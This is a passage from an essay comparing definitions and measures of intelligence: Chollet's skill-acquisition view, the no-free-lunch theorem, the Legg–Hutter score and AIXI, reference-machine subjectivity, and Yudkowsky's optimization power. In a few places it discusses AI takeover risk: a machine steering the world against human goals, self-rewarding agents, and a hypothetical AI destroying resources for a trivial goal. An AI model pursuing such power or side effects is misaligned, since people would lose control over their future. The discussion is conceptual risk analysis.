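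Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who uses "savant" for a system that is superhuman at some things and far below people at others. Her wider term "hyperintelligence" covers both savants and superintelligences. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that many autistic people object to the idea of the savant because of the stereotype behind it, and suggest treating such a mind as one with an unusual pattern of skills. Schneider also reserves "strict AGI" for a machine that behaves like a normal person on ordinary mental tasks, so a chatbot would have to get worse at many things to qualify. She warns that people who wait for such a machine as a sign that superintelligence is close may wait too long. Kelly finds the unevenness of machine abilities reassuring, but Schneider thinks it could lead people to miss the danger.

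Even on the linear model, a machine could pass the human level without resembling a human, just as two hikers can reach the same height by different paths. Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further and deny that intelligence has a well-defined highest point.

Their own terms, "familiar" and "strange", describe how much an intelligence thinks "like us", not how high it ranks, so a familiar intelligence isn't necessarily a better one. An intelligence can be outwardly familiar, by acting as people do, or inwardly familiar, by using the same mechanisms. Outward familiarity is close to what earlier sections called human-likeness, and a Turing test checks for it in conversation. Dogs are more familiar than octopuses, and octopuses are more familiar than AI systems because they at least have to find food and mates.

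Image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures, can be capable and still fail in strange ways. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that no person would notice, yet the classifier gives it a completely wrong label. In 2015 Ian Goodfellow and his colleagues took such failures as evidence that classifiers had not learned the underlying concepts. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that classifiers respond consistently to real features of the altered pictures that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that these systems reason in an alien way, and that their blind spots don't disprove their intelligence, just as optical illusions don't disprove a person's. Likewise, they hold that a brilliant result on one kind of test is not evidence of broad ability.

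This is good advice about testing, but they also make a prediction that needs more support. They think savants are much more likely than a machine that beats people at virtually everything, because people will probably keep some advantages for as long as their minds are built differently from machines. A difference in design is a reason to expect different mistakes, but it doesn't guarantee that each design will be better at something. An electronic calculator works nothing like an abacus and is better at every kind of arithmetic. Whether people keep any advantages depends on how machine abilities develop, and we can't settle that by counting the dimensions of intelligence.

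### Skill and the ability to acquire it

François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, objects to ranking systems by their test scores for a different reason. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can "buy" it by building in knowledge of the task, or supplying unlimited training data, until the system performs as well as they like. Suppose two chess players have the same rating, but one reached it after a hundred games and the other after a million. Chollet would call the first more intelligent, provided that both started with the same knowledge.

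Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills over some range of tasks, taking account of what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had and how far the new tasks differed from the old ones. No single task can therefore demonstrate intelligence, unless the task is to learn many others. Chollet agrees with the critics who said that machines' mastery of chess wasn't real thinking, and whom AI researchers accused of changing the standard once machines had met it. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have used a general ability to learn, whereas a chess program's skill reflects the intelligence of the researchers who wrote it.

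Chollet's definition separates learning from performance, but it doesn't provide a universal scale. If system A learns languages faster and system B learns practical skills faster, their ranking again depends on how much weight each kind of learning gets. Chollet accepts this, since his measure applies only to a stated range of tasks. Within that range, his definition can be used to rank systems, so it allows more comparison than Kelly's view does.

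Chollet's standard also leaves out how capable a machine is once it has learned, which matters for the argument about risk. A machine that needed a million times as much experience as a person to learn military strategy would be unintelligent by this standard, but with that experience it could still win a war.

### LeCun and Hassabis on whether people are general

In December 2025 the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, which is highly specialised and only feels general. He gave the example of chess, which he said people are terrible at because they lack the memory to explore many possible sequences of moves. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind,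 replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis granted that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but said that brains, like the large models behind modern AI, are approximate Turing machines and could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

LeCun and three co-authors answered in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that even if brains are roughly universal in Turing's sense, real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. People don't notice the rest because they can't perceive their own blind spots. The co-authors say that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess for a human but not objectively good, since it is not hard to write a program that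 plays far better.

LeCun has the better argument here, because even a home computer from 1985 is universal in that sense. Universality is therefore too weak to capture what people mean by general intelligence. But LeCun's standard is too strict, since no finite system could do well at every possible problem. Hassabis made the more useful point that people, remarkably, invented chess, science and the 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Human abilities extend far beyond the tasks they evolved for, even if they cover only a tiny fraction of all possible tasks.

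LeCun's position is also less reassuring about superintelligence than it seems. If the best human chess player is bad at chess, there is a lot of room above human performance, at least in chess. The paper proposes that researchers aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can adapt to exceed people at any task they can do and can also learn useful tasks that they can't. LeCun rejects the word "general", but a system that had finished adapting to all of these tasks would be ultraintelligent by Good's definition.

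### The no-free-lunch theorem

Pluralists often support their view with a theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. They proved that any two algorithms perform equally well on average over all possible problems, so an algorithm that beats another on some problems must do worse on others. In a 2017 essay, Chollet concluded from the theorem that general intelligence does not exist.

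A small example shows why this is true. Suppose a coin is tossed three times, and two simple rules predict the second and third results. One always predicts that the previous result will repeat, and the other always predicts a change. There are eight possible sequences.

| Sequences | Correct predictions, "same again" | Correct predictions, "change" |
|---|---|---|
| HHH, TTT | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| HTH, THT | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
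| HHT, HTT, THH, TTH | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| All eight | 8 of 16 | 8 of 16 |

A cleverer rule would do no better overall, because whatever the first results are, half of the sequences that begin with them continue with heads and half with tails.

The theorem gives every possible sequence equal weight, but in the real world some sequences are more likely than others. Someone who thought all sequences equally likely would still give even odds on the next toss after seeing a coin land heads a thousand times in a row. In a world like that, nobody could learn anything from experience. Yudkowsky makes this argument against Chollet's essay in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He quotes Aaronson, who calls the theorem trivial and thinks citing it to show the limits of AI is "not a promising sign".

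Yudkowsky compares several ways of predicting a coin. One rule always gives heads a 73% chance. It is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias and bad for most others. A second rule, due to Laplace, learns from the results so far. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives the next toss a probability of heads of

(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2).

Laplace's rule puts the chance of heads at 1/2 before any tosses and at 5/6 after four heads and no tails. If the coin has a 73% bias, the rule will be close to that figure after a couple of hundred tosses, and it works just as well for any other bias. But it misses patterns in the order of the results. If they repeat heads, tails, tails, the rule settles on a one-third chance of heads, while a person soon notices the pattern. Yudkowsky therefore ranks the person above Laplace's rule in generality, and the rule above the fixed guess. This ranking applies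 to the kinds of pattern that the real world tends to produce. If the coin is fair, the more general predictors lose very little.

Chollet also wrote that an octopus is specialised in being an octopus and a human in being human. Yudkowsky answers that the human speciality is much broader, since people can walk on the Moon and octopuses can't. People would fail in a universe where the past was no guide to the future, but machines don't need to work in such a universe.

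Hoel admits that the theorem covers all possible problems without regard to how likely they are, so he relies on a looser principle that every improvement involves a trade-off. He imagines a "superorganism" that withstands heat better than bacteria at deep-sea vents, divides faster than other bacteria and hunts better than a pack of orcas. Such a creature is easy to define but impossible to build, and he thinks the same is true of superintelligence. But the superorganism has to meet a higher standard than Good's ultraintelligent machine, which has to beat only people rather than every species at its own speciality. One of Hoel's readers replied that such trade-offs haven't stopped people from being better than lizards at a huge variety of problems. Hoel has since accepted that single AI systems can do well at many tasks, and he expects human-equivalent AI in his lifetime, but he still thinks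 superintelligence is impossible.

LeCun and his co-authors argue that if a system spreads a fixed amount of energy over more tasks, each task gets less. They doubt that one AI could fold both proteins and laundry as well as two specialised systems could. They also acknowledge that training on several tasks can help when the tasks have a common structure, and that it hurts when they compete for the same capacity. How much breadth reduces performance therefore varies from case to case. Even where the reduction is large, a general machine might perform worse than a specialised one but still better than every person.

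### Generality relative to chosen tasks

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Angshul Majumdar argues that a system is general only relative to a family of tasks, a probability for each task, a measure of performance and a budget of time, memory and other resources. A claim that a system is general has no definite truth value unless it specifies these. The argument does not assume that all problems are equally likely.

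His proof uses a system that does one task well and another badly, and a test whose pass mark lies between its two scores. The system passes if the first task is certain to come up and fails if the second is. The system is the same in both cases, so generality can't be a property of the system alone.

Majumdar also argues that a tiny change in the mix of tasks can destroy generality, but his proof doesn't show this. Suppose a system counts as general if it fails at most 5% of the time, and it currently fails 1% of the time. Tasks that it always fails would have to make up about 4% of the new mix to push it over the limit. Only a system already at the limit could stop counting as general after an arbitrarily small change.

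His main result is correct, but it concerns whether a system passes a given standard. Arguments about superintelligence also depend on comparing systems, and changing the mix of tasks can raise or lower two systems' scores without changing which is ahead.

### Dominance without a scale

*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives the main reply to Kelly, using an example from baseball. Playing centre field takes several skills, including running, throwing and hitting. Every centre fielder in the major leagues is far better than the post's author at each of them, so it is clear who is the better player without deciding how much each skill should count.

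The same holds for machines. Suppose a third system, C, scores 95 on theorems, 85 on repairs and 75 on translation. It beats A by 5, 45 and 5 points, and B by 35, 5 and 10. C has a higher weighted average than either under any positive weights, because it leads on every task. Converting a test's marks to another scale, such as Elo points, doesn't change this as long as better performance still gets a higher number. A machine that outperformed people on every task they care about would be superintelligent under any such weighting, so Kelly was wrong to call "smarter than humans" meaningless.

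A commenter on the post objected that people know which skills make up centre-fielding but don't know the components of intelligence. The reply doesn't depend on knowing them, because people can compare results on whole tasks, just as a spectator can see that one team plays better without knowing why.

Kelly could also answer that no single machine will ever dominate people. He says machines as a class outdo people at running, lifting and precise cutting, but no one machine beats an average person at everything physical. Dominance in intellectual work, however, may not require a single machine. If there is a program for each task that beats people at it, a developer can connect the programs and add another that sends each job to the right one. LeCun and his co-authors expect the strongest systems to combine specialists in roughly this way. The hard part would be work that needs many abilities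 at once, such as running a hospital. Choosing and coordinating the specialists is a large part of that work, and the combined system would have to beat people at this too in order to dominate them.

### Comparisons that dominance does not settle

Complete dominance is also a very demanding standard, because people can divide tasks as finely as they like. Labelling pictures that researchers have altered to fool a particular machine is a task, and a strange intelligence will probably always lose to people at something of this kind. Most definitions of superintelligence therefore refer to "nearly all" tasks, which again requires weighting the tasks, since someone has to judge whether the exceptions matter.

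A few exceptions may make little difference. Suppose that C scored only 60 on translation, below both A and B. With equal weights, its average would still be 80, well ahead of theirs. If theorems and repairs counted equally, translation would have to count more than five times as much as either one to put A ahead of C, and more than eight times as much to put B ahead. Anyone who denied that C was the most capable of the three would have to defend giving translation that much weight, which would be an odd priority.

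Comparisons between machines far above people are harder. If the best people scored 30 on all three tasks, A and B would both dominate them, but which of the two was more intelligent would still depend on the weights. If each machine in a series dominates its maker, intelligence clearly rises along the series, because the tenth machine dominates the first. But if the tenth were better than the ninth at theorems and worse at repairs, there might be no fact about which was more intelligent. This problem doesn't undermine Good's claim that machines could surpass people, but the idea that intelligence then keeps rising through many generations requires either continued dominance or an agreed set of weights.

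Someone also has to choose the tasks, because no agent can dominate all others over every computable task. LeCun and his co-authors limit theirs to tasks that people can do and other tasks that have "utility", which they don't define, though they mention economic value and social agreement as possible standards. The same machine could be judged differently under each. If the list covers only paid work, it leaves out much of what people value in one another, such as friendship. If it includes writing a memoir of one's own childhood, no machine can do everything on it. A shorter list is enough for the argument about catastrophic risk, because a machine that beat everyone at the power-conferring tasks in Carlsmith's first premise could be dangerous even if it could not fold laundry.

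## The view that intelligence is one scale of success across all tasks

Pluralists object that someone always has to choose which tasks count and how much. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to remove that choice in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They count every task that a computer program could set, and give simpler tasks more weight. Their formula, the Legg–Hutter score, gives any agent, such as a person, a rat or a machine, a single number.

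### How the score works

Legg and Hutter compared many definitions of intelligence and summarised them as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In their framework, an agent takes actions, and its environment responds to each one with an observation and a numerical reward. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best guess is always one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are heavily biased towards heads, a good player notices after a while and starts guessing two. The agent can learn from the rewards what it should do without anyone explaining the goal, as an animal learns a trick from treats.

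An agent's success in an environment is the total reward it can expect to collect there. Legg and Hutter allow only environments where the total reward never exceeds 1, so that no agent can collect an infinite reward. They include every such environment that a computer could simulate, even those that behave randomly.

There are infinitely many of these, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter weight them by Kolmogorov complexity, written *K*, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has a low *K*, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A random string of the same length almost certainly has a very high *K*, because no program much shorter than the string will print it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight. The score of an agent *π* is then

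Υ(*π*) = Σ<sub>*μ*</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> × *V*(*μ*, *π*)

where *V*(*μ*, *π*) is the total reward that *π* can expect in the environment *μ*, and the sum runs over all the environments.

The weights are a version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 to come next. The formula 2*k*<sup>4</sup> − 20*k*<sup>3</sup> + 70*k*<sup>2</sup> − 98*k* + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but 58 would be the wrong answer on an IQ test. Legg and Hutter want their measure to favour agents that also expect simple patterns. Because the weights are unequal, the no-free-lunch theorem, which assumes that every possible problem has the same weight, doesn't apply to the score.

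The score ranks some simple agents in a sensible order. An agent that acts at random does badly on almost every task. One that keeps a table of which action has brought the best reward after each observation does better, and one that also remembers its previous action does better still. An agent that plans two steps ahead can beat all of these in a game where it must climb a slide, for no reward, before it is rewarded for sliding down.

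Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, scores below the agent with the table. Chess takes a fairly long program to describe, so it has little weight in the score, and Deep Blue can do nothing else. This ranking is right if the score is meant to capture generality, but it would not help someone choose an agent to win a chess match. Legg and Hutter suspect that people might not score especially well either, because much of the brain is specialised for information from human senses.

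### AIXI and the ceiling

Hutter had already described the agent with the highest possible score, which he named AIXI. At every step, AIXI considers all the computable environments that fit what has happened so far, giving more weight to simpler ones. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward over all possible futures. An agent built for one environment can beat AIXI there, but no agent has a higher weighted average across all environments.

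Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can work out *K* in every case. To be sure that a program is the shortest one that does a job, you would have to rule out every shorter one. Some of those will still be running when you check, and no general method can tell whether they will eventually finish the job or run for ever. Even if *K* were known, going through all possible futures would take far too long. Programmers can write approximations that improve with more computation, but according to Genewein and colleagues, the brute-force versions need very rapid increases in computation to make steady gains in score.

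On the most formal definition available, intelligence cannot grow without limit, because the score has a maximum. No environment gives a total reward of more than 1, and the weights add up to at most 1, so no agent can score more than 1. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) points out that even AIXI must score less than 1, because one of the computable environments gives no reward whatever the agent does. The paper also proves that computable agents can get as close to AIXI's score as you like but never reach it. For every machine there is therefore a possible machine with a higher score, but the gains must eventually become tiny.

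This ceiling is a weaker argument against superintelligence than it may seem. If the shortest description of chess took 1,000 bits, going from hopeless to perfect play would add at most 2<sup>−1000</sup>, or about 10<sup>−301</sup>, to an agent's score. Most tasks people care about probably take even longer to describe, so two machines could have almost identical scores even if only one could cure cancer.

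The ceiling also depends on averaging rewards that have a limit. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) instead measures ability by the difficulty of the problems an agent can solve, on a scale from zero to infinity. The problems are sequences to continue, such as "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro", which lists Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy. A problem's difficulty depends on how much information a small language model needs, beyond the sequence, to produce the right continuation, and on how long it takes. Each extra bit of difficulty doubles the search a solver may need. Twelve language models did worse as difficulty rose, as expected if the scale works, and the test includes problems too hard for any of them. Whether intelligence has a maximum therefore depends partly on which formal measure one uses.

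### What the score leaves out

The reward comes from the environment, so the score doesn't show what an agent would do if nobody were rewarding it. The same machine could get the maximum score both in an environment that rewards curing diseases and in one that rewards spreading them. Legg and Hutter considered putting the reward inside the agent, which would be more like human pain and pleasure. But an agent with complete control over its own rewards could give itself the maximum all the time, which they compare to a person taking drugs.

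The score also depends on whether an agent is trying to get the reward, so it measures ability only in agents that are. Leike and Hutter describe AIXI's "twin sister", which uses the same reasoning to collect as little reward as possible. It has the lowest possible score, although finding the worst action in every situation is just as hard as finding the best one. A highly capable machine that ignored the rewards and pursued some other goal could also score below a less capable one that pursued them.

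Legg and Hutter deliberately leave the amount of computation an agent uses out of their measure of intelligence, as *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) also notes. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. They take a similar view of the enormous table of ready-made replies that Aaronson discussed. A machine that did well in a huge range of environments by looking up its answers would score highly, and they "simply do not care" how it did so. Ignoring computation is reasonable when judging what a machine can do, but not when predicting whether anyone will build it.

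The score partly reflects how fast an agent learns. An agent collects little while it is still finding out which actions bring reward, and because the total reward is limited, it may never make up the loss. Chollet's measure also reflects learning speed, but it adjusts for how much the agent knew at the start.

### How Google DeepMind uses the scale

Genewein and colleagues place three kinds of system on the continuum of Legg–Hutter scores. The lowest is AGI, which they define as a system that performs about as well as the median person on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman in many respects, because current models already exceed people at many things. Artificial superintelligence is next, and it has to outperform the tens of thousands of experts described earlier while taking a year or less, compared with their ten. The highest is AIXI, which they call Universal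 AI.

They considered another definition, which would count a machine as superintelligent once people could no longer improve its results by working with it. They rejected this definition partly because people might become very capable with AI's help, which would make the standard much harder to meet. A system that matched human experts at a broad range of tasks without surpassing them would fall between their definitions of AGI and superintelligence.

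Nobody has computed the Legg–Hutter score of a person, a language model or a team of experts. Genewein and colleagues say they use the score as a guide to what happens when one judges intelligence by larger and larger sets of tasks, rather than literally. They need a clear gap between AGI and superintelligence, not an exact threshold for either. They also accept that real systems may be far above people at some tasks and below them at others, even if the underlying scale is smooth.

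"All computable tasks" may seem too broad a standard to some readers, since it includes countless tasks that nobody would ever want done. Genewein and colleagues suggest that one could count only tasks "of current and future human interest", or give those tasks more weight. A strict limit would invalidate many of the theorems about AIXI, and either change would bring human purposes back into a measure that Legg and Hutter designed to avoid them. Human purposes are already part of DeepMind's definition of superintelligence, which requires superhuman ability in virtually all domains "of human interest and activity". Wolfram could fairly say that this supports his view, although how well a machine does the chosen tasks is still a matter of fact.

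### The ranking depends on the reference machine

The most serious objection to the score is about how it measures simplicity. A program's length depends on the language it is written in. Drawing a circle takes only a few characters in a language with a built-in command for it, but might take a page in another. Legg and Hutter therefore have to fix a universal computer, called the reference machine, on which to measure the shortest programs, and a different machine gives different weights.

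Suppose there are only three environments, and their shortest programs on one machine take one, two and three bits. Their weights are then 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. On a second machine, the second environment's shortest program takes three bits, so its weight falls to 1/8. A specialist does perfectly in the first environment and fails in the others, while a generalist does fairly well in all three.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Score on first machine | Score on second machine |
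|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Generalist | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5375 | 0.425 |

The generalist is more intelligent when measured with the first reference machine and the specialist when measured with the second, although neither agent has changed. Pluralists raise the same problem about weighted averages, except that here the reference machine sets the weights.

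Any universal computer can run another's programs through an interpreter, a program that translates between them, so switching reference machines adds at most the interpreter's length to *K*. But even a very short interpreter of 100 bits could change a weight by a factor of 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that switching could change which of two agents ranks higher, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines if the reference machines were simple.

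Leike and Hutter showed eight years later how large the effect can be. Suppose that AIXI, using some ordinary reference machine, would start by turning left. Another reference machine can put 99.9% of the weight on a single environment, where turning left at the start means no reward ever again and doing anything else means full reward forever. Under this weighting, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts by turning right scores at least 0.999, even if it never does anything intelligent afterwards.

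Leike and Hutter also showed that a bad reference machine can ruin AIXI's behaviour. One such machine gives great weight to an environment where the agent loses all future reward if it departs from a chosen policy, such as doing nothing. An AIXI that reasons with this machine will do nothing as long as it expects at least a little reward that way, so it never discovers that the danger is imaginary. For every computable policy, including doing nothing, there is a reference machine on which that policy scores almost as high as any agent can. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is "entirely subjective", although Hutter himself invented AIXI and helped to invent the score.

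### Why no agent dominates another

Dominance, described in the last section, avoids the problem of weights. An agent is Pareto optimal if no other agent dominates it. Leike and Hutter proved that every agent is Pareto optimal over all computable environments. Hutter's earlier proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal is therefore not a good reason to regard AIXI as the ideal agent, though it had looked like one.

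To prove this, suppose that agent A dominates agent B. The two must act differently at some point, or they would do equally well everywhere. Take the first such point that matters, and imagine an environment in which both agents reach it. If an agent does what B would do there, the environment gives full reward for ever, and otherwise it gives none. This environment is computable, so it is on the list, and B does better in it than A. Leike and Hutter call such environments "buddy environments", because every agent has some that favour it.

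For example, suppose one calculator gives four as the sum of two and two, and another gives five. There is a computable environment that rewards only the answer five, so the working calculator doesn't dominate the broken one over all computable tasks.

A working calculator dominates a broken one on the tasks people use calculators for, so the theorem doesn't rule out machines that dominate people at everything people care about. But the theorem does show that if every possible task counts, there is no ranking unless the tasks are weighted. Anyone who wants a ranking has to leave out the environments that reward wrong answers, or give them very little weight. Legg and Hutter hoped that weighting environments by simplicity would be enough to do this, but it works only with a well-chosen reference machine.

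### Finding a natural reference machine

Leike and Hutter think that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, and that the results could guide a search for natural ones. Allowing only machines that can run an ordinary machine's programs with a short interpreter, and the reverse, wouldn't exclude enough. Their bad machine needs an interpreter of only about ten bits to run ordinary programs if the threshold for "a little reward" is a thousandth. The interpreter in the other direction can also be short, because its length depends mainly on the ordinary machine and on the policy, and "do nothing" is a very short policy. This restriction also requires someone to decide which machine is ordinary.

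Markus Müller tried to avoid relying on one chosen universal machine by considering all of them together. A machine would count as natural if many others could imitate it with short programs, with more weight given to imitators that were themselves natural. This required a set of weights that stayed the same when he repeated the calculation, but he found that none exists.

*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives a partial answer. If some class of machines is especially good for prediction, that class can't include machines that assign arbitrary weights. This would exclude Leike and Hutter's examples, but it wouldn't narrow the choice to one machine.

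People could also agree on a reference machine, as they agreed on the length of a metre. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues that if everyone settles on a suitable machine, the exact choice matters little. That argument concerns prediction, where it is fairly convincing. An agent predicting a sequence sees the right answer after every guess, so a bad reference machine causes only a limited number of extra mistakes. But an agent that has to act sees only the results of its own actions, and a single bad one may be irreversible. Leike and Hutter show that such agents have no comparable guarantee.

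Others have proposed choosing the machine to suit particular purposes. Peter Sunehag and Hutter studied how to start from one machine and build another on which the most useful programs are short. Hernández-Orallo uses a language model as the machine, on which "the kings and queens of England" is a short program because the model already encodes the list. Genewein and colleagues suggest training a predictor on as much data as possible from interesting sources. These are sensible ways to make a useful test, but none gives a measure independent of human interests. An alien with a different history would choose a different language model and could rank the same two agents in the opposite order.

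Even so, the choice of reference machine matters little for Good's comparison, because his machine would outperform people at every intellectual activity. The choice matters much more when comparing two superintelligences with different strengths, or when saying how many times more intelligent one is than the other.

### Is averaging the right way to judge an agent?

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) object to the weights whichever machine is used. They know of no serious reason to believe that simpler environments are more likely to be real than complex ones, and point out that science finds both simplicity and complexity everywhere. Elementary particles are simple, but they combine into cells, plants and mammals.

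Mathematics partly supports giving simpler environments more weight. There are infinitely many environments, their weights must add up to a finite total, and only finitely many environments have programs below any given length. The weights must therefore fall towards zero as programs get longer, under any weighting. But they don't have to halve with each extra bit, and a particular complex environment can have more weight than a particular simple one.

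Dominitz and Manski also observe that a weighted average is only one reasonable way to make decisions under uncertainty. A cautious person might compare the worst results instead. In the table above, the specialist's worst result is 0 and the generalist's is 0.4, so the generalist wins. Another method compares each agent's largest regret, where regret is how far the agent falls short of the best available result in an environment. The specialist's largest regret is 0.9, in the second and third environments, and the generalist's is 0.6, in the first, so the generalist wins again. Neither method uses weights, so both results hold on either machine.

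These methods cannot rank agents if every computable environment counts. Every agent's worst result is then zero, because one environment never gives any reward. Every agent's largest regret is also the maximum possible, because for any agent, some environment rewards only a long password that the agent is very unlikely to enter. Dominitz and Manski would reply that nobody should consider such a huge range of possibilities. In their view, much of intelligence is working out which possibilities are realistic.

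Dominitz and Manski give surveys as an example. Suppose 70% of people answer a poll and 60% of those say yes. If nothing is known about the others, the true share who would say yes could be anywhere from 42% to 72%. Reporting exactly 60% assumes that the people who didn't answer are just like those who did. A larger poll with the same response rate wouldn't narrow the range. Dominitz and Manski doubt that current AI systems will be better than people at finding credible assumptions to narrow it, and they regard sheer computing power as a tool, like an abacus, rather than as intelligence.

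This is a good criticism of the idea that considering every possibility is the highest form of intelligence. But AIXI's weights change as it gains experience, so it too eventually concentrates on a smaller set of environments. If the missing answers leave the matter open, they do so for both people and machines, so they are no reason to think that people will do better.

### Can software be intelligent without hardware?

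In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023), Michael Timothy Bennett thinks that the trouble with reference machines comes from a deeper mistake. Descartes held that the mind was separate from the body and controlled it through the pineal gland. Bennett thinks AI researchers make a similar error when they treat software as a mind that controls hardware. A program does nothing until a machine interprets it, and what it does depends on the machine. If a robot's left and right wheels were wired the wrong way round, a perfect navigation program would drive it into walls. Bennett concludes that claims about the intelligence of software alone are subjective.

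Bennett is right about software alone, but the Legg–Hutter formula doesn't require separating software from hardware. Legg and Hutter define an agent by how it acts in response to what it has observed, and their examples include a person pushing buttons on a keyboard. The formula can therefore score the whole robot, including its program and wiring. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), which uses a finite list of tasks, also treats measured intelligence as a property of an algorithm and its hardware together. Bennett's objection therefore applies to the claim that AIXI is the best possible program, but not to comparisons between working machines.

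AIXI is a dualist in Bennett's sense, because it treats its environment as separate from itself and has no concept of being a physical object. Critics worry that an approximation of AIXI might drop an anvil on its own computer, because it could not represent the possibility that this would stop it from thinking. Cole Wyeth, who contributed to *From AGI to ASI*, admits in *responses to all criticisms of aixi* that AIXI's separation from its environment is unrealistic. He expects a small modification to fix this, and remarks that people survived for thousands of years while believing their minds were separate from their bodies. Wyeth also thinks one could replace AIXI's reward with almost any other goal. The problem of goal alignment would then be roughly that of choosing a goal that matches human values, which AIXI does not solve.

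Bennett offers his own upper bound on intelligence. He recommends that a learner choose the least specific policy that fits all its examples, because that policy is the most likely to work in new cases. His proof assumes that all tasks are equally likely, so his bound also depends on a choice of weights, although he defends equal weights as impartial between goals. No finite machine can reach the bound, and he infers that AGI will be "safer, but more limited" than people have supposed. But people are finite too, and the bound doesn't show how close they are to it.

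## The view that power to reach goals is what matters

On the fourth view, what matters is whether a machine can steer the world towards the outcomes it prefers better than people can steer it towards theirs. If it can, and those outcomes conflict, people will lose control of their future. This argument doesn't require a definition of intelligence, so the faults of the Legg–Hutter score don't weaken it.

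Yudkowsky, who holds this view, compares predicting what a powerful machine will achieve to predicting the result of a chess game. A beginner can't foresee a champion's moves but can foresee who will win. Similarly, someone who thinks a machine is powerful and knows roughly what its goals are should expect it to reach them, even if they don't know how it will. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Measuring Optimization Power* proposes a numerical measure of this power.

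### Optimization power

Suppose a room has ten switches, each on or off, giving 1,024 possible settings. A machine prefers the first nine switches to be on and has no preference about the tenth. It reliably reaches one of the two settings that fit. Setting the switches at random would do as well only once in 512 tries on average. Since 512 is 2<sup>9</sup>, the machine has 9 bits of optimization power. In general, one divides the total number of outcomes by the number that the system ranks at least as high as the one it reached, then takes the logarithm to base 2. Each extra bit halves the share of outcomes that rank high enough, so a system with 20 bits reaches an outcome in roughly the top millionth.

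The calculation requires knowing what the system prefers. Any particular result of 30 coin tosses has odds of about one in a billion, so someone could claim that a hidden mind wanted exactly that result and had 30 bits of power. Yudkowsky answers that attributing preferences to a system must shorten the description of what happens. Stating the hidden mind's supposed preference takes as long as listing the tosses, whereas "the champion is trying to win" takes a few words and predicts the end of game after game. Wolfram says much the same about the falling rock. He thinks people speak of goals when that gives a simpler description.

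The result also depends on how outcomes are counted. Someone who recorded only whether the first nine switches were all on would count two outcomes instead of 1,024, and the same achievement would be worth 1 bit. Outcomes can also have unequal weights. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) assumes a default distribution, such as the chance of each outcome if the agent does nothing. If each switch had a 90% chance of being on anyway, all nine would be on 39% of the time, and the achievement would be worth only about 1.4 bits.

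The number of bits of optimization a task takes is a poor guide to its difficulty. One reader compared two tasks that each require an output of ten million bits. In the first, no two neighbouring bits may match, so only two outputs are correct. In the second, the output must be a recording of a pleasant song. Vastly more outputs are correct, so the second task takes fewer bits of optimization, yet it is hard, while a few lines of code can do the first. Yudkowsky replied that the first task would be harder for someone who could only try outputs at random. He thought people find the song more impressive because they immediately see the short program for the first task.

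The number also doesn't measure how dangerous a system is. Another commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin will not land heads on its next toss. It vaporises the coin, then encloses a star to power endless checks that the coin is gone. By Yudkowsky's measure, it has exerted about 1 bit of optimisation power, because a random outcome would have met its goal half the time. The measure covers only what the system prefers, so it leaves out the destruction, which is a side effect.

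Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which means hitting small targets in many fields without using excessive resources, rather than as bits in a single case. He accepts that nobody can calculate exact figures for most real problems. The "cross-domain" requirement again raises the pluralists' question of which fields count, but the risk argument can work with a short list, such as the power-conferring tasks in Carlsmith's first premise.

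The economist Robin Hanson asked what distinguishes optimization power from wealth, which also lets people achieve unlikely things. Another reader imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He can now steer the world far better than Einstein could, but nobody would call him more intelligent. Conversely, a brilliant machine with no connection to the outside world can't steer anything. The village idiot example is useful for the risk argument because it shows that the ability to get results doesn't always match the ability to think.

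### The orthogonality thesis

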